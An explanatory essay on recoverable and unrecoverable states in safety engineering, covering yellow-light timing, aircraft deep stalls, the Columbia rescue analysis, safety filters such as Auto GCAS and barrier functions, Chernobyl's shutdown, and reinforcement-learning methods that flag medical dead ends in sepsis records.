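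Retting, Ferguson and Farmer (2008) found a smaller effect in Philadelphia in *Reducing red light running through longer yellow signal timing*. Adding about one second of yellow on six approaches reduced violations by 36%. The city then installed red-light cameras, and violations fell by a further 96%, to under 3% of the original number. A camera can't help a driver who has no way to comply, so most of the drivers who still ran the red after the yellow was lengthened must have been able to avoid it by braking harder or approaching more slowly. Dead ends seem to have been the smaller part of the problem at these junctions.

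The all-red phase is on the recovery side of the bow-tie because it gives a car that entered late time to leave. When Wu and colleagues lengthened it, violations did not fall. We would expect this of a recovery control, and we can't tell from a count of violations whether it prevented collisions. At some sites, violations by left-turning drivers went up. Drivers may have relied on the extra protection, but the sensors also had difficulty detecting violations at some left turns.

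Well-timed yellow lights reduce red-light running by 36 to 50% but crashes by only 8 to 14%, according to the US Federal Highway Administration's *Yellow Change Intervals*. Many crashes at junctions presumably have causes other than red-light running.

### The deep stall

A driver is trapped in the dilemma zone for a few seconds, but an aircraft in a deep stall can be in a dead end for more than a minute with its engines running and nothing broken.

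On 22 October 1963, the prototype of the BAC One-Eleven, a British short-haul jet, took off to test how it behaved in a stall, which happens when the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, the fifth stall began between 15,000 and 16,000 feet. The elevators, the tail surfaces that raise and lower the nose, responded at first but then floated fully up, although the pilot was pushing hard to lower the nose. The aircraft sank almost level at about 55 m/s. At one point the crew applied full power, which pitched the nose up. All seven people on board died.

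Flying's *Deep Stall Aerodynamics* explains how the One-Eleven could get stuck in a deep stall. The aircraft had swept wings, engines at the rear and a tailplane on top of the fin. When a swept wing stalls, its lift shifts forward and raises the nose, which deepens the stall. The pilot has to lower the nose to recover, but the turbulent air behind the wing now covers the high tailplane, so the elevators can no longer do this.

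A different design can make the same state recoverable. In *A Parametric Study of Factors Influencing the Deep-Stall Pitch-Up Characteristics*, Powers (1966) simulated jets with high tailplanes on an analogue computer. He concluded that, with the light damping usual in a deep stall, recovery should always be possible if the controls can still produce a slight nose-down force throughout. He also found that differences between designs mattered little if recovery began within about 5° of the initial stall. When it began later, the aircraft with the strongest tendency to pitch up lost far more height.

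According to an account quoted in *Deep-stall protection*, a thread on a pilots' forum, engineers gave the One-Eleven powered elevators, a reshaped front edge to the wing and a stick pusher. The pusher forces the control column forward before the wing stalls. *Flying* describes the pusher as a direct result of the 1963 crash, and it later became common on similar airliners.

The AAIB's *Report of the Public Inquiry into the causes and circumstances* (1973), on the crash of a Trident airliner near Staines, west of London, explains how such a system works. Two probes measure the angle at which the air meets the aircraft. Several degrees before the stall, a signal from either probe makes the control columns shake as a warning. If the angle keeps rising and both probes agree, a pneumatic ram pushes the columns forward. The designers required agreement for the push because a false push is more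 dangerous than a false warning.

Test aircraft also carried recovery devices, and one caused an accident. In August 1964, another One-Eleven was flying stall tests with a parachute in its tail that could pull the nose down. The Aviation Safety Network records that the pilot wrongly believed he was in a stable stall and released the parachute, although the aircraft was responding normally and had reached 225 knots. He kept the parachute attached, and its drag forced him to land in a field with the wheels up, though nobody was hurt. The flight could have continued if he had jettisoned the parachute.

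Prevention has not reduced $p$ to zero either. *Flying* lists a Canadair regional jet lost on a test flight in 1993 and a Russian Tu-154 airliner lost over Ukraine in 2006. The aircraft's shape still allows a deep stall if the safeguards fail.

### Columbia: giving up too soon

People can also mistake a recoverable state for a dead end. When the space shuttle Columbia launched on 16 January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off its fuel tank and struck the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, NASA staff made three separate requests for pictures of the wing, but managers did not pursue them. The shuttle broke up on re-entry on 1 February, and its seven astronauts died.

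According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), managers believed that foam could not seriously damage the shuttle. They also assumed, during the flight and afterwards, that nothing could have been done even if someone had found the damage. The board asked NASA to check the second assumption.

NASA's engineers assumed that a spacewalk on the fifth day would reveal the hole. By resting and saving supplies, the crew could have lasted until 15 February, when the canisters that removed carbon dioxide would have run out. The shuttle Atlantis was already being prepared for a launch on 1 March. Three shifts working around the clock could have had it ready by 10 February without skipping any necessary test, which would have left five days to reach Columbia and transfer the crew by spacewalk. The engineers also considered filling the hole with scrap metal and a bag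 of water that would freeze, but rated this repair "high risk". The board called the rescue "challenging but feasible", provided managers had been certain of the damage before the seventh day.

The real chance of a rescue was probably small. NASA's ground rules assumed early detection and a quick decision, "with no regard to risk". According to Spaceflight Now's *Columbia rescue mission feasible, but unlikely* (2003), such a mission had virtually no chance of happening. CBS News reported that the board's chairman, Harold Gehman, called a rescue "problematic" because foam had come off the same part of Atlantis's tank the previous October and nobody had fixed the problem.

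Even a small chance of success can make a rescue worth trying. Atlantis would have carried four astronauts to rescue Columbia's seven. If $q$ is the chance of losing the four and $r$ the chance of bringing the seven home, the attempt saves $7r - 4q$ lives on average. Shuttles had been lost on two of 113 flights, which puts $q$ at about 1.8%, so the rescue is worth trying if $r$ is above about 1%. If the hurried launch were five times as dangerous as usual, $r$ would have to be above about 5%.

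Believing that $r$ is zero can also make it zero. A manager who is sure that no rescue is possible has little reason to look for damage, and without an early inspection the time for a rescue runs out. The board recommended an inspection early in every mission and the ability to make repairs in orbit.

The same report contains a strong case for prevention. The shuttle's design rules prohibited the tank from shedding foam that could endanger the crew. Yet foam had come off this part of the tank on about one in ten of the flights with good pictures. Each safe landing made the problem look more like routine maintenance. After foam came off in October 2002, managers scheduled two more flights before the investigation into the cause was due to finish, and Columbia's was the second.

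### Causes nobody foresaw

Recovery can work even when nobody predicted the cause, an advantage the formula leaves out. A fire brigade doesn't need to know how a fire will start. Suppose again that $p$ is 2% and $r$ is 50%, and that 30% of entries have causes nobody has thought of. Preventing every known cause still leaves a 0.3% chance of loss, while raising $r$ to 90% with no prevention leaves 0.2%.

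There is some evidence that general preparations help against many threats. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of which regions would best withstand global catastrophes, finds that isolation, self-sufficiency in food, good government and decentralisation help against a range of disasters. But these strengths can conflict, and no region is resilient against everything. General preparations also do not help a system that is in a dead end.

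Prevention can also cover unforeseen causes if it responds to the state of the system. The Trident that crashed near Staines on 18 June 1972 had both this kind of protection and a kind that guarded against a specific mistake. Its wings had movable front edges, called droops, which the crew were supposed to retract only above 225 knots. A mechanical lock blocked the droop lever while the flaps were extended by more than 7°, to stop a pilot from mistaking it for the flap lever and pulling it. Once the flaps were up, the lever was free, because nobody could see why a pilot would move it then. On this flight, someone retracted the droops at 162 knots.

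The lock did not prevent a mistake its designers had not expected. The stick pusher still operated two seconds later, because it responded to the angle of the airflow regardless of the cause. It operated twice more before a crew member switched it off. The aircraft entered a deep stall and hit the ground 22 seconds later, killing all 118 people on board. The AAIB report finds that the crew could have recovered by extending the droops again at any time before they disabled the pusher.

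### The cost of too much prevention

The inquiry did not blame the manufacturer for leaving the lever unlocked. It judged that before 1970, a designer who added a lock linked to airspeed could fairly have been accused of excessive caution, since "One cannot baulk everything." Every safeguard adds complexity, and some change the behaviour they are meant to control. The FHWA warns that if a yellow light is too long, drivers may treat it as part of the green and run the red deliberately. *Effect of yellow interval timing on red light violation frequency* reports that drivers adapt to a longer yellow, but not enough to cancel its benefit when it is lengthened by 0.5 to 1.5 s, to a total of no more than 5.5 s.

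False alarms are a more general problem, because most runs are safe. Suppose that 200 of every 10,000 runs would enter a critical state. A monitor that catches 90% of them and wrongly stops 5% of the others will stop 180 dangerous runs and 490 safe ones. If rescue never works, the monitor does more good than harm as long as a needless stop does less than 37% as much harm as a loss. If rescue works half the time, the limit is 18%, and if it works nine times in ten, the limit is under 4%. Where a needless stop can kill, as when a doctor withholds a drug that the patient needed, a good rescue service may be safer than a monitor.

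False alarms also reduce trust. About 70% of the stall warnings reported to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) were genuine, and none of the incidents ended in a stall or an irrecoverable loss of control. On the Trident fleet, the shaker occasionally gave false warnings, and until 1966 pilots were instructed to switch off the whole system, including the pusher, if they suspected one. The pusher had made no false pushes in flight in the six and a half years before Staines. According to the AAIB report, pilots had probably not been told clearly enough how much more reliable the pusher was than the shaker.

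## How early a safety system must step in

The Trident's stick pusher was a safety filter. In *The Safety Filter*, a review of such systems in robotics, Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) find three parts in every design: a monitor, a fallback policy, and a scheme for replacing or adjusting the normal controller's actions. In the Trident, the probes were the monitor and the forward push was the fallback. A filter with all three parts can guarantee safety under stated assumptions. How early it has to act depends on how far reality might differ from those assumptions.

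### Why a filter works

Let $\Omega$ be the set of states from which the fallback policy, used from then on, avoids failure forever. The monitor permits an action only if the next state is certain to lie in $\Omega$, and the fallback policy acts whenever the monitor rejects one. The proof that this keeps the system safe takes four steps:

1. The system starts in $\Omega$.
2. If the monitor permits an action, the next state is in $\Omega$, because that is what the monitor checked.
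3. If the monitor rejects an action, the fallback policy acts instead. It can avoid failure forever from the present state, so it can also do so from the next one, which is therefore in $\Omega$ as well.
4. Every later state is in $\Omega$ by the same reasoning, and $\Omega$ contains no failures.

The car approaching a broken-down lorry at 30 m/s needs 75 m to stop with its fallback, full braking at 6 m/s². Suppose the monitor runs every tenth of a second, in which the car covers 3 m, and the driver holds speed. At 79 m from the lorry, the monitor permits this because the car will still have 76 m at the next check. At 76 m, holding speed would leave only 73 m, so the monitor applies the brakes and the car stops 1 m short of the lorry.

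The proof does not depend on how the normal controller works, so the controller can be a student pilot or an untested neural network, and engineers can replace it without rechecking the filter. The fallback policy may never act. Hsu and colleagues point out that the filter may "merely conserve the option to use it at a later time".

The fallback policy determines how much freedom the controller has. If the car's fallback braked at only 3 m/s², $\Omega$ would begin 150 m from the lorry, and the filter would intervene there even though the car could safely travel another 75 m before braking. With the best possible fallback, $\Omega$ is the whole safe set.

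The same reasoning works when the system can see only part of its surroundings. Hsu and colleagues consider a robot in an unmapped building that rejects any move that would leave it unable to stop within the space it has already seen to be free. Later discoveries can only add to that space, so the guarantee still holds. A driver who stays slow enough to stop within the reach of the headlights is following the same rule, which works as long as nothing moves into the road.

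### From 75 m to 125 m

The least restrictive filter overrides only actions that would immediately take the system out of the safe set. For the car, it acts 75 m from the lorry. If the brakes then take one second to respond, the car travels another 30 m first and hits the lorry at about 19 m/s. To allow for the delay, the filter has to act at 105 m.

Even 105 m is enough only if the brakes are as strong as the filter assumes. If they manage 5 m/s² instead of 6, the car hits the lorry at about 12 m/s. The distance sensor may be wrong too. With a delay $\tau$, a weakest credible braking rate $a_{\min}$ and a largest credible distance error $e$, the filter must act at a measured distance of

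$$d = v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a_{\min}} + e.$$

| What the filter allows for | Distance at which it must act |
|---|---|
| Perfect braking at 6 m/s² | 75 m |
| A delay of 1 s as well | 105 m |
| Brakes that manage only 5 m/s² as well | 120 m |
| A sensor that reads up to 5 m too far as well | 125 m |

The margin is therefore 50 m at this speed, but the same allowances add about 24 m at 15 m/s and about 72 m at 40 m/s. A fixed margin of 50 m would be larger than needed in town and too small on a fast road.

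When one event can cause several errors, the safety margin has to cover their sum. This can look pessimistic because a slow response, weak brakes and a sensor error seldom occur together by chance, but they can share a cause. Rain, for example, makes the road slippery and can also confuse a camera. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) simulated an aircraft that taxied down a runway using a neural network trained on images from clear mornings. When rain began 20 seconds into the run, the network's estimates of position and heading deteriorated immediately, and all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway.

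A larger margin means more interference, but a competent operator notices only if the system acts before they would have. A driver who brakes at a comfortable 3 m/s² starts at least 150 m from the lorry, so a filter set to 125 m would never affect them. One who habitually brakes at 4 m/s² can wait until about 113 m, so the car would brake first. The best place for the boundary is between the point where attentive people normally act and the point where the margin runs out. In this example those two points are close together, and on a wet road the margin might run out before people normally act.

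### Limiting how fast the system approaches the boundary

A filter that does nothing until the boundary and then applies the full fallback is abrupt. A control barrier function makes the intervention gradual by limiting how quickly the system may use up its remaining safety. It is a function $h$ that is positive inside a safe region and zero on its edge, and the filter permits only actions for which

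$$\dot h \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\dot h$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is a positive constant. Far from the edge $h$ is large, so it may fall quickly. Near the edge it may fall only slowly, and on the edge not at all. Under this rule $h$ can shrink no faster than $e^{-\alpha t}$, which never reaches zero. Among the permitted actions, the filter chooses the one closest to what the normal controller requested.

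The value function for the car, $h = d - v^2/2a$, can serve as the barrier function. If the car accelerates at $u$, with braking counted as negative, then $\dot h = -v(1 + u/a)$, and the condition becomes

$$u \le a\left(\frac{\alpha h}{v} - 1\right).$$

The table gives the highest acceleration that this allows a car travelling at 30 m/s.

| Distance to the lorry | $h$ | Limit with $\alpha$ = 0.5 per second | Limit with $\alpha$ = 2 per second |
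|---|---|---|---|
| 150 m | 75 m | +1.5 m/s² | no effective limit |
| 135 m | 60 m | 0 | no effective limit |
| 105 m | 30 m | −3 m/s² | no effective limit |
| 90 m | 15 m | −4.5 m/s² | 0 |
| 75 m | 0 | −6 m/s² | −6 m/s² |

With the smaller $\alpha$, if the driver keeps trying to hold 30 m/s, the system starts braking at 135 m. The car slows as it approaches, so it never needs full braking. Braking peaks at about 4.9 m/s², so the car would avoid the lorry even if its brakes could manage only 5 m/s². With the larger $\alpha$, braking starts at 90 m and builds to almost 6 m/s². A car limited to 5 m/s² would crash, because 90 m is already its point of no return. Intervening early therefore provides some margin for errors not included in the model, but the amount depends on the situation and a designer still has to work it out.

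A computer that updates the controls at intervals of $\Delta t$ also needs $\alpha$ below $1/\Delta t$, or a single step could use up all the remaining safety margin. Finding a valid $h$ is harder. The distance to the lorry does not work as $h$, because it changes at a rate of $-v$ whatever the brakes are doing and so places no limit on them. Hsu and colleagues report that the known methods for constructing barrier functions suit only restricted types of system and scale poorly.

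Gradual intervention also helps when the normal controller is still learning. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, observe that after a hard switch the executed action no longer depends on the one the learner chose, so the learner gets little information about how to avoid the next override. Their system instead executes a weighted average of the safe action and the learner's action, and the safe action's weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 with the risk. Blending also reduces the random variation that the learner uses to explore, and at $\lambda = 0.5$ the variance falls to a quarter. They report that the system was about as safe as standard filters on simulated tasks, and they also used it to train a real cart to balance a pole.

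Averaging two actions can be unsafe. If the learner steers left around an obstacle and the fallback steers right, an equal blend of the two leads straight into it. The method lets designers keep a hard override for such cases.

### Simulating the fallback in advance

The safe set or a barrier function may be too hard to compute for a complicated system. A backup-based filter needs only a fallback policy, a model of the system, and a small region already known to be safe, such as standing still in a lay-by. It simulates the fallback and checks that the system would reach the region without failing on the way. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares three methods that do this in different ways.

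Model predictive shielding simulates the normal controller for one short interval, followed by the fallback. If the simulated path is safe, the normal controller acts for that interval; otherwise, the fallback takes over. Backup CBF (control barrier function) applies the barrier condition to the simulated fallback path. It changes the normal controller's action only as much as needed to ensure that switching to the fallback immediately is always safe. Gatekeeper runs the same simulation as model predictive shielding but tries many switching times and chooses the latest safe one.

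The choice of switching time matters because a fallback can be unavailable for a while and then become available again. For example, a car's fallback might be to move into an empty lane two lanes to the right, with another vehicle in the lane between. A filter that checks only the next instant will make the car change lanes before it draws level with that vehicle, because the fallback is about to be blocked. The gatekeeper method can let the car pass the vehicle and change lanes later if necessary, because the lane ahead is clear.

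Kim and colleagues prove that gatekeeper leaves the controller alone in every state where model predictive shielding does, because it tries the switching time that model predictive shielding uses as well as others. They prove the same for Backup CBF, except for states on the edge of the region where that method is inactive. They also ran five simulated trials in each of two scenarios. In the first, a robot had to get along a hallway while an obstacle as wide as the hallway and twice as fast as the robot repeatedly swept through. The only refuge was a pocket at the side. The second scenario was a motorway like the one just described.

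| Method | Time controller left alone, hallway | Robot reached its goal | Time controller left alone, motorway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backup CBF | 28.8% | no | 60.8% |
| Model predictive shielding | 55.3% | no | 67.5% |
| gatekeeper | 87.5% | yes | 100% |

In the hallway, the first two filters kept the robot safe but stopped it from doing its job, because they sent it back to the pocket whenever the obstacle approached. With gatekeeper, the robot hid once and then left when the simulation showed that it would have a safe way out later. Trying many switching times took about 11 milliseconds per decision, or 1.3 when the computer tried them in parallel.

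Gatekeeper gives the system more freedom, but it may permit a stretch in which the fallback would not work if the system needed it immediately. On the motorway, that is the time spent alongside the other vehicle. Safety then depends on predicting where everything will be over several seconds, whereas the other two methods always keep an immediate way out. The scenarios test how much each filter interferes, but not how it copes with an obstacle that moves unexpectedly. Where predictions are poor, the method that intervenes least may be the wrong choice.

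### A last-moment filter on the F-16

In May 2016, a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly 9 g. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, was calling "two recover!" for the third time when the F-16 rolled level and pulled up by itself, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

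The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, had taken over. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, it continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled to wings level and pulled up at 5 g, and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the path, with a buffer added, touches the terrain, the system carries out the manoeuvre. It is a backup-based filter with a single, fixed fallback, which makes it easy to verify and familiar to pilots.

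Its designers ranked three requirements: first do no harm, then do not interfere, and only then prevent collisions. This order proved critical to the system's acceptance, even though its purpose was to prevent collisions. Pilots fly low deliberately, and one told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

To find out how late the system could act, researchers in 1995 had pilots dive at the ground at various angles and speeds and start a recovery when they became uncomfortable. The designers concluded that pilots would not find an intervention a nuisance if it came with less than 1.5 seconds to spare, since an alert pilot would already have pulled up by then. At 400 knots, an aircraft travels about 310 m in 1.5 seconds, so even a system that the US Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) describes as acting "at the last instant" has a short time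 to work.

Because the system must do no harm, there are times when it must not act. These include landing, refuelling in the air, flying too slowly for the recovery manoeuvre, and flying at too high an angle to the airflow. It must also stay inactive if a component it relies on has failed. For example, a faulty navigation unit could cause it to roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Pilots can interrupt a recovery, turn the system off, or choose a mode with smaller buffers for low flying.

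The US Air Force's Air Combat Command reports that testing of the automatic ground collision avoidance system ended in 2010 after 103 flights and 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure. The system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014, according to AFRL's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*. The laboratory estimates that it can prevent 98 per cent of crashes in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground, which account for three quarters of F-16 deaths. The F-35 received the system in 2019, and technicians were still servicing the F-16 version in March 2026, according to Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

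The number of saves is good evidence that the fallback works in real dives. It does not measure the margin, because it excludes recoveries that came too late and does not show how close the successful ones were to failing.

### How filters fail

The proof assumes that the system starts in a state from which the fallback works. Some systems have no fallback that works everywhere. A car can usually stop, but a fixed-wing aircraft cannot, so its fallback may be to circle in clear air, which must be within reach. A delivery drone that loses its vision can land, but Sinha and colleagues point out that it might come down in trees or on a road. They change the normal flight so that the drone can always reach a place where it can land safely without its cameras. If a filter is added after somebody else has planned the route, there may be no such place nearby when the drone needs one.

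Stopping can itself be dangerous. A car that halts in a motorway lane to avoid the lorry ahead becomes an obstacle for the one behind. If the filter's failure set contains only frontal collisions, this counts as a success. A filter can also be so cautious that it makes the machine useless. Hsu and colleagues describe prototype self-driving cars that could not find a safe enough gap in moderately busy motorway traffic and took the exit instead.

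Near the boundary, control can alternate rapidly between the controller and the fallback. If the car's brakes achieve 6.5 m/s² when the filter assumes 6, each moment of braking gains a little more margin than the filter predicted. After about 1.2 seconds, the extra margin lets the driver resume control for a tenth of a second. That uses up the margin, and the brakes come on again. This switching wears out machinery and alarms passengers. One remedy is to latch the fallback, so that it stays in control until a separate condition is met. Auto GCAS, for instance, keeps control until the aircraft is clear of the terrain. Another remedy is to intervene gradually, as a barrier function does.

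Two filters can also conflict. An aircraft may have one filter to keep it from hitting the ground and another to keep it inside its permitted airspace. When both dangers are imminent, some designs deal with the more urgent one first and accept that the aircraft may cross the other boundary. An integrated filter can look for a manoeuvre that avoids both, but it costs more to build and test.

The fallback can make matters worse. The best-known case is the emergency shutdown at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. The reactor, a Soviet RBMK, had control rods that slowed the nuclear reaction by absorbing neutrons. Most rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part. When a rod was fully withdrawn, the graphite sat in the middle of the core with water beneath it. As the rod went back in, the graphite pushed this water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite,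 so the reaction there briefly sped up before the absorber arrived.

The emergency shutdown worked if enough control rods were already partly inserted, but on the night of the Chernobyl accident the operators had withdrawn nearly all of them. The rods needed about 18 seconds to go in fully, and within seconds of the order to shut down, the power surged and destroyed the reactor. Steam in the cooling channels was also speeding up the reaction, and analysts have disagreed about how much of the surge the rods caused. Engineers at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania had observed in 1983 that inserting the rods could raise the power. The operating rules set a minimum number of rods to keep in the core but did not make clear that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

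The shutdown was thus a fallback with a limited $\Omega$, and nothing stopped the reactor from leaving $\Omega$. A monitor built on the proof would have checked before each rod withdrawal whether the shutdown would still work afterwards. It would have had to intervene well before anyone had a reason to press the button.

### What would show that a margin is large enough

Long operation without an accident is weak evidence that the filter works, because it may rarely have had to act. Tests that trigger the fallback near the boundary are much more informative. If $n$ independent trials produce no failure, the failure rate is below about $3/n$ with 95 per cent confidence. For the 1,670 pull-ups of Auto GCAS, this gives an upper bound of 0.18 per cent, or one in 560, if the test dives resembled real ones. Showing a rate below one in 100,000 this way would take 300,000 pull-ups without a failure.

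Engineers learn more from each test if they record how much margin was left, not only whether the system survived. The car that acts at 125 m should stop 20 m short of the lorry if the delay is the full second but the brakes and sensor work perfectly. If that distance falls to 10 m over a year of tests, the brakes are probably wearing out, and the engineers can see this before any car has crashed. They also need to measure the delay, the braking and the sensor error separately in the worst conditions the system will meet, because a good average is weak evidence about the bounds.

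A monitor needs new tests when conditions differ from those in which it was originally tested. Sinha and colleagues use a modest number of trial runs in the new setting to adjust the threshold at which the monitor treats its cameras as unreliable, and obtain a guarantee that holds with a chosen probability. More trials strengthen the guarantee, and it takes far fewer than retraining the vision system would. The designer still has to choose how large a vision error to tolerate. Tolerating larger errors triggers the fallback less often but makes normal operation more cautious.

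Mathematical verification can cover every case within the assumed bounds, including those that tests miss. In *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026) examined a learned controller for a simulated car that had completed 1,000 sampled runs without any unsafe behaviour. Their analysis could not certify the controller and found a possible violation after three steps. Either the runs had missed a rare failure, or the analysis, which overestimates where the car can go, had raised a false alarm. They then changed the controller's action in 39 small regions of the state space, some of which the sampled runs almost never visited. This let them certify the controller without needing to establish which explanation was right.

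## Learning from records and trials where the dead ends are

A safety filter usually relies on a model of the system. Nobody has a good enough model of a patient with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, but hospitals have records of what doctors did and which patients died. A robot learning a new task may also lack a model, but engineers can let it fail and put it back at the start. Both records and trials can show where dead ends probably lie. Records cover only the treatments doctors chose. Engineers can test far more actions in trials, but some of those trials have to end in failure.

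### Dead ends in intensive care

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, searched hospital records for dead ends, with the patient's death as the failure. They also defined the opposite, a rescue state, from which some course of treatment is certain to lead to recovery. One wrong treatment can take a patient out of a rescue state. A patient who has a 60% chance of survival even with the best treatment is in neither state.

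Fatemi and colleagues used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards how good each action is in each state. Such programs usually look for the best action, but the researchers looked for treatments to avoid. They did so because finding the best treatment requires knowing how all the others would have turned out, whereas a record of bad outcomes may be enough to identify one to avoid.

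They learned two value functions. The first, $Q_D(s,a)$, comes from a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise. The second, $Q_R(s,a)$, comes from a reward of +1 if the patient recovers. If the learning were perfect, $-Q_D(s,a)$ would be the lowest chance of death that any later care could achieve after treatment $a$ in state $s$. It has three parts:

$$-Q_D(s,a) = P_D + F_D + M_D.$$

$P_D$ is the chance that the treatment leads to a dead end, $F_D$ the chance that the patient dies at once, and $M_D$ the chance that the patient avoids both but still dies later despite the best care. In a dead end, $Q_D$ is −1 for every treatment.

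The method then limits how often a policy $\pi$ may choose a treatment:

$$\pi(s,a) \le 1 + Q_D(s,a).$$

Suppose a treatment leads to a dead end half the time and kills at once one time in ten. In the other 40% of cases, it leaves patients in a state where one in four die even with the best care. Then $-Q_D$ is 0.5 + 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.7, and doctors should choose the treatment at most 30% of the time. Because $M_D$ cannot be negative, a treatment with an 80% chance of leading to a dead end or immediate death should never be chosen more than 20% of the time, and applying this limit doesn't require listing the dead ends first.

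The rule caps how often a policy can choose each treatment separately, so a policy may choose a treatment with a 10% risk up to 90% of the time, even if another has no risk. In a dead end every cap is zero, so no policy can obey the rule.

If every hospital stay ends in death or recovery, perfect versions of the two functions would contain the same information, since $Q_R$ would equal $1 + Q_D$. Fatemi and colleagues trained them separately and raised a flag only when both indicated danger, using each function to check for errors in the other.

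### How early the flags appeared

The records covered 19,611 sepsis patients at a Boston hospital, of whom 1,881 died. For each four-hour period, they listed 44 measurements and one of 25 treatments, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of drugs that raise blood pressure. One neural network summarised the patient's history as a state, and two more estimated the value functions. The researchers tested the networks on 2,660 survivors and 282 patients who died, none of whose records they had used in training.

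A patient got a red flag when the median $Q_D$ over the 25 treatments was −0.25 or lower and the median $Q_R$ was 0.75 or lower. At least half of the treatments then had an estimated risk of death of 25% or more, which is serious but far from the certainty that defines a dead end. A yellow flag used looser limits of −0.15 and 0.85. The table shows the share of patients with a flag at different times before the end of their record.

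| Hours before the end | Red, died | Red, survived | Red or yellow, died | Red or yellow, survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72 | 0.0% | 0.2% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
| 48 | 2.7% | 0.2% | 12.4% | 1.7% |
| 24 | 10.6% | 0.1% | 24.0% | 1.5% |
| 12 | 14.7% | 0.2% | 31.8% | 1.9% |
| 8 | 17.8% | 0.2% | 33.4% | 1.7% |
| 4 | 22.0% | 0.3% | 39.6% | 1.8% |

Most of the patients who died had no flag even four hours before the end. Survivors rarely had one, but there were about nine times as many of them. Among 1,000 patients with the same death rate, red flags 24 hours before the end would pick out about ten who die and one who survives. Red and yellow flags together would pick out about 23 who die and 14 who survive. At 48 hours, they would pick out about 12 who die and 15 who survive, so more than half of the flagged patients would live.

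About 89% of the patients who died had no flag in their first eight hours, which suggests that most were not beyond saving when they arrived. Fatemi and colleagues also studied 151 patients with records that ran long enough before and after their first flag. On average, those who lived and those who died were in similar condition until the flag, then diverged. The researchers interpret this as a critical point at which treatment may decide the outcome. A first flag does not mark a dead end, since 77 of the 151 patients survived.

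The treatments these patients received scored worse than the five best-rated of the 25. Fatemi and colleagues took this as a sign that better treatments were available. But the scores come from the same networks, and nobody tested whether the patients would have done better with the higher-rated treatments. The researchers had not tried the method on another hospital's records or asked doctors to review its advice.

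A follow-up, *Risk Sensitive Dead-end Identification in Safety-Critical Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Killian, Parbhoo and Ghassemi, 2023), reported warnings 10 hours earlier on average and detected 20% more cases. Its networks estimate the whole distribution of outcomes and raise a flag based on the average of the worst part, for example the worst tenth. If the only outcomes are death, scored −1, and survival, scored 0, a 5% risk of death means that half of the worst tenth are deaths, so the average is −0.5. At a risk of 10% or more, it is −1. With perfect estimates, the original method could give the same warnings with a lower threshold. Real networks make errors, so the two methods can differ in practice, but much of the extra warning time may come from accepting weaker evidence.

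### What records cannot show

Records cannot prove that a state is a dead end, because they contain only the treatments that somebody tried. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) shows how few combinations of state and treatment are well documented in ICU-Sepsis, a widely used simulation based on records from the same database. The simulation has 713 patient states and 25 treatments, or 17,825 combinations, but only 2,238 of them occur more than 20 times in the records. An average state therefore has about three well-documented treatments, and the simulation's designers had to invent the effects of the other 22.

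If everyone who received the three common treatments died, the state looks like a dead end, although one of the other 22 might work. Even if 21 patients received one of the common treatments and all died, its true survival rate could still be as high as 13% at the usual 95% confidence level.

By default, the simulation assumes that a rare treatment works as well as the average of the common ones. It can instead assume that a rare treatment always kills. A policy that picks treatments at random saves 78% of the simulated patients under the first assumption and 1% under the second. The survival rate under the doctors' policy drops from 78% to 42%. If rare treatments had large benefits that nobody has recorded, the random policy could in principle save 99.7%.

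Alif and colleagues then compared pairs of learned policies to see which was better. When at least one of the two used rare treatments, only 6.6% of the comparisons could be decided from the records without assuming anything about what those treatments do. Assuming that rare treatments have no hidden benefit raised this to 46.3%. But that assumption cannot help identify a dead end, because a state is not a dead end if an untried treatment would work there.

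Final outcomes are also a noisy measure of the quality of care. *medR* (2026) notes that a robust patient may survive poor treatment and a very sick patient may die despite excellent treatment. In its tests on sepsis and ventilation, a policy trained only on whether patients survived got the lowest return. The paper recommends rewarding immediate improvements in the patient's condition instead. Doctors also tend to give the strongest treatments to the sickest patients, which can make those treatments look deadly.

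The 2021 study also treated the last entry in the record of a patient who died as the moment of death, though that entry could mark when doctors disconnected life support or the patient asked for treatment to stop. The networks may therefore have learned partly to recognise patients whom doctors had stopped trying to save.

Hospitals cannot settle these questions by trying random treatments on very ill people, so researchers keep working from records. *On Safer Reinforcement Learning for Sedation and Analgesia in Intensive Care* (2026), for example, uses records of 47,144 intensive-care stays to learn how to dose sedatives and painkillers.

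### Learning from trials that can be reset

A robot in a simulator can try actions that don't appear in any record, because the simulator can be restarted after a failure. A learner needs different kinds of guarantees when a failure would be permanent.

*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) gave a robot two policies. The task policy pursues the goal, and the recovery policy only tries to stay safe. A safety critic estimates the chance that an action will lead to a failure, giving less weight to failures further in the future. If the estimate is above a threshold, the recovery policy acts instead. This is a safety filter with a learned monitor and a learned fallback, so it has no proof of safety unless both are accurate.

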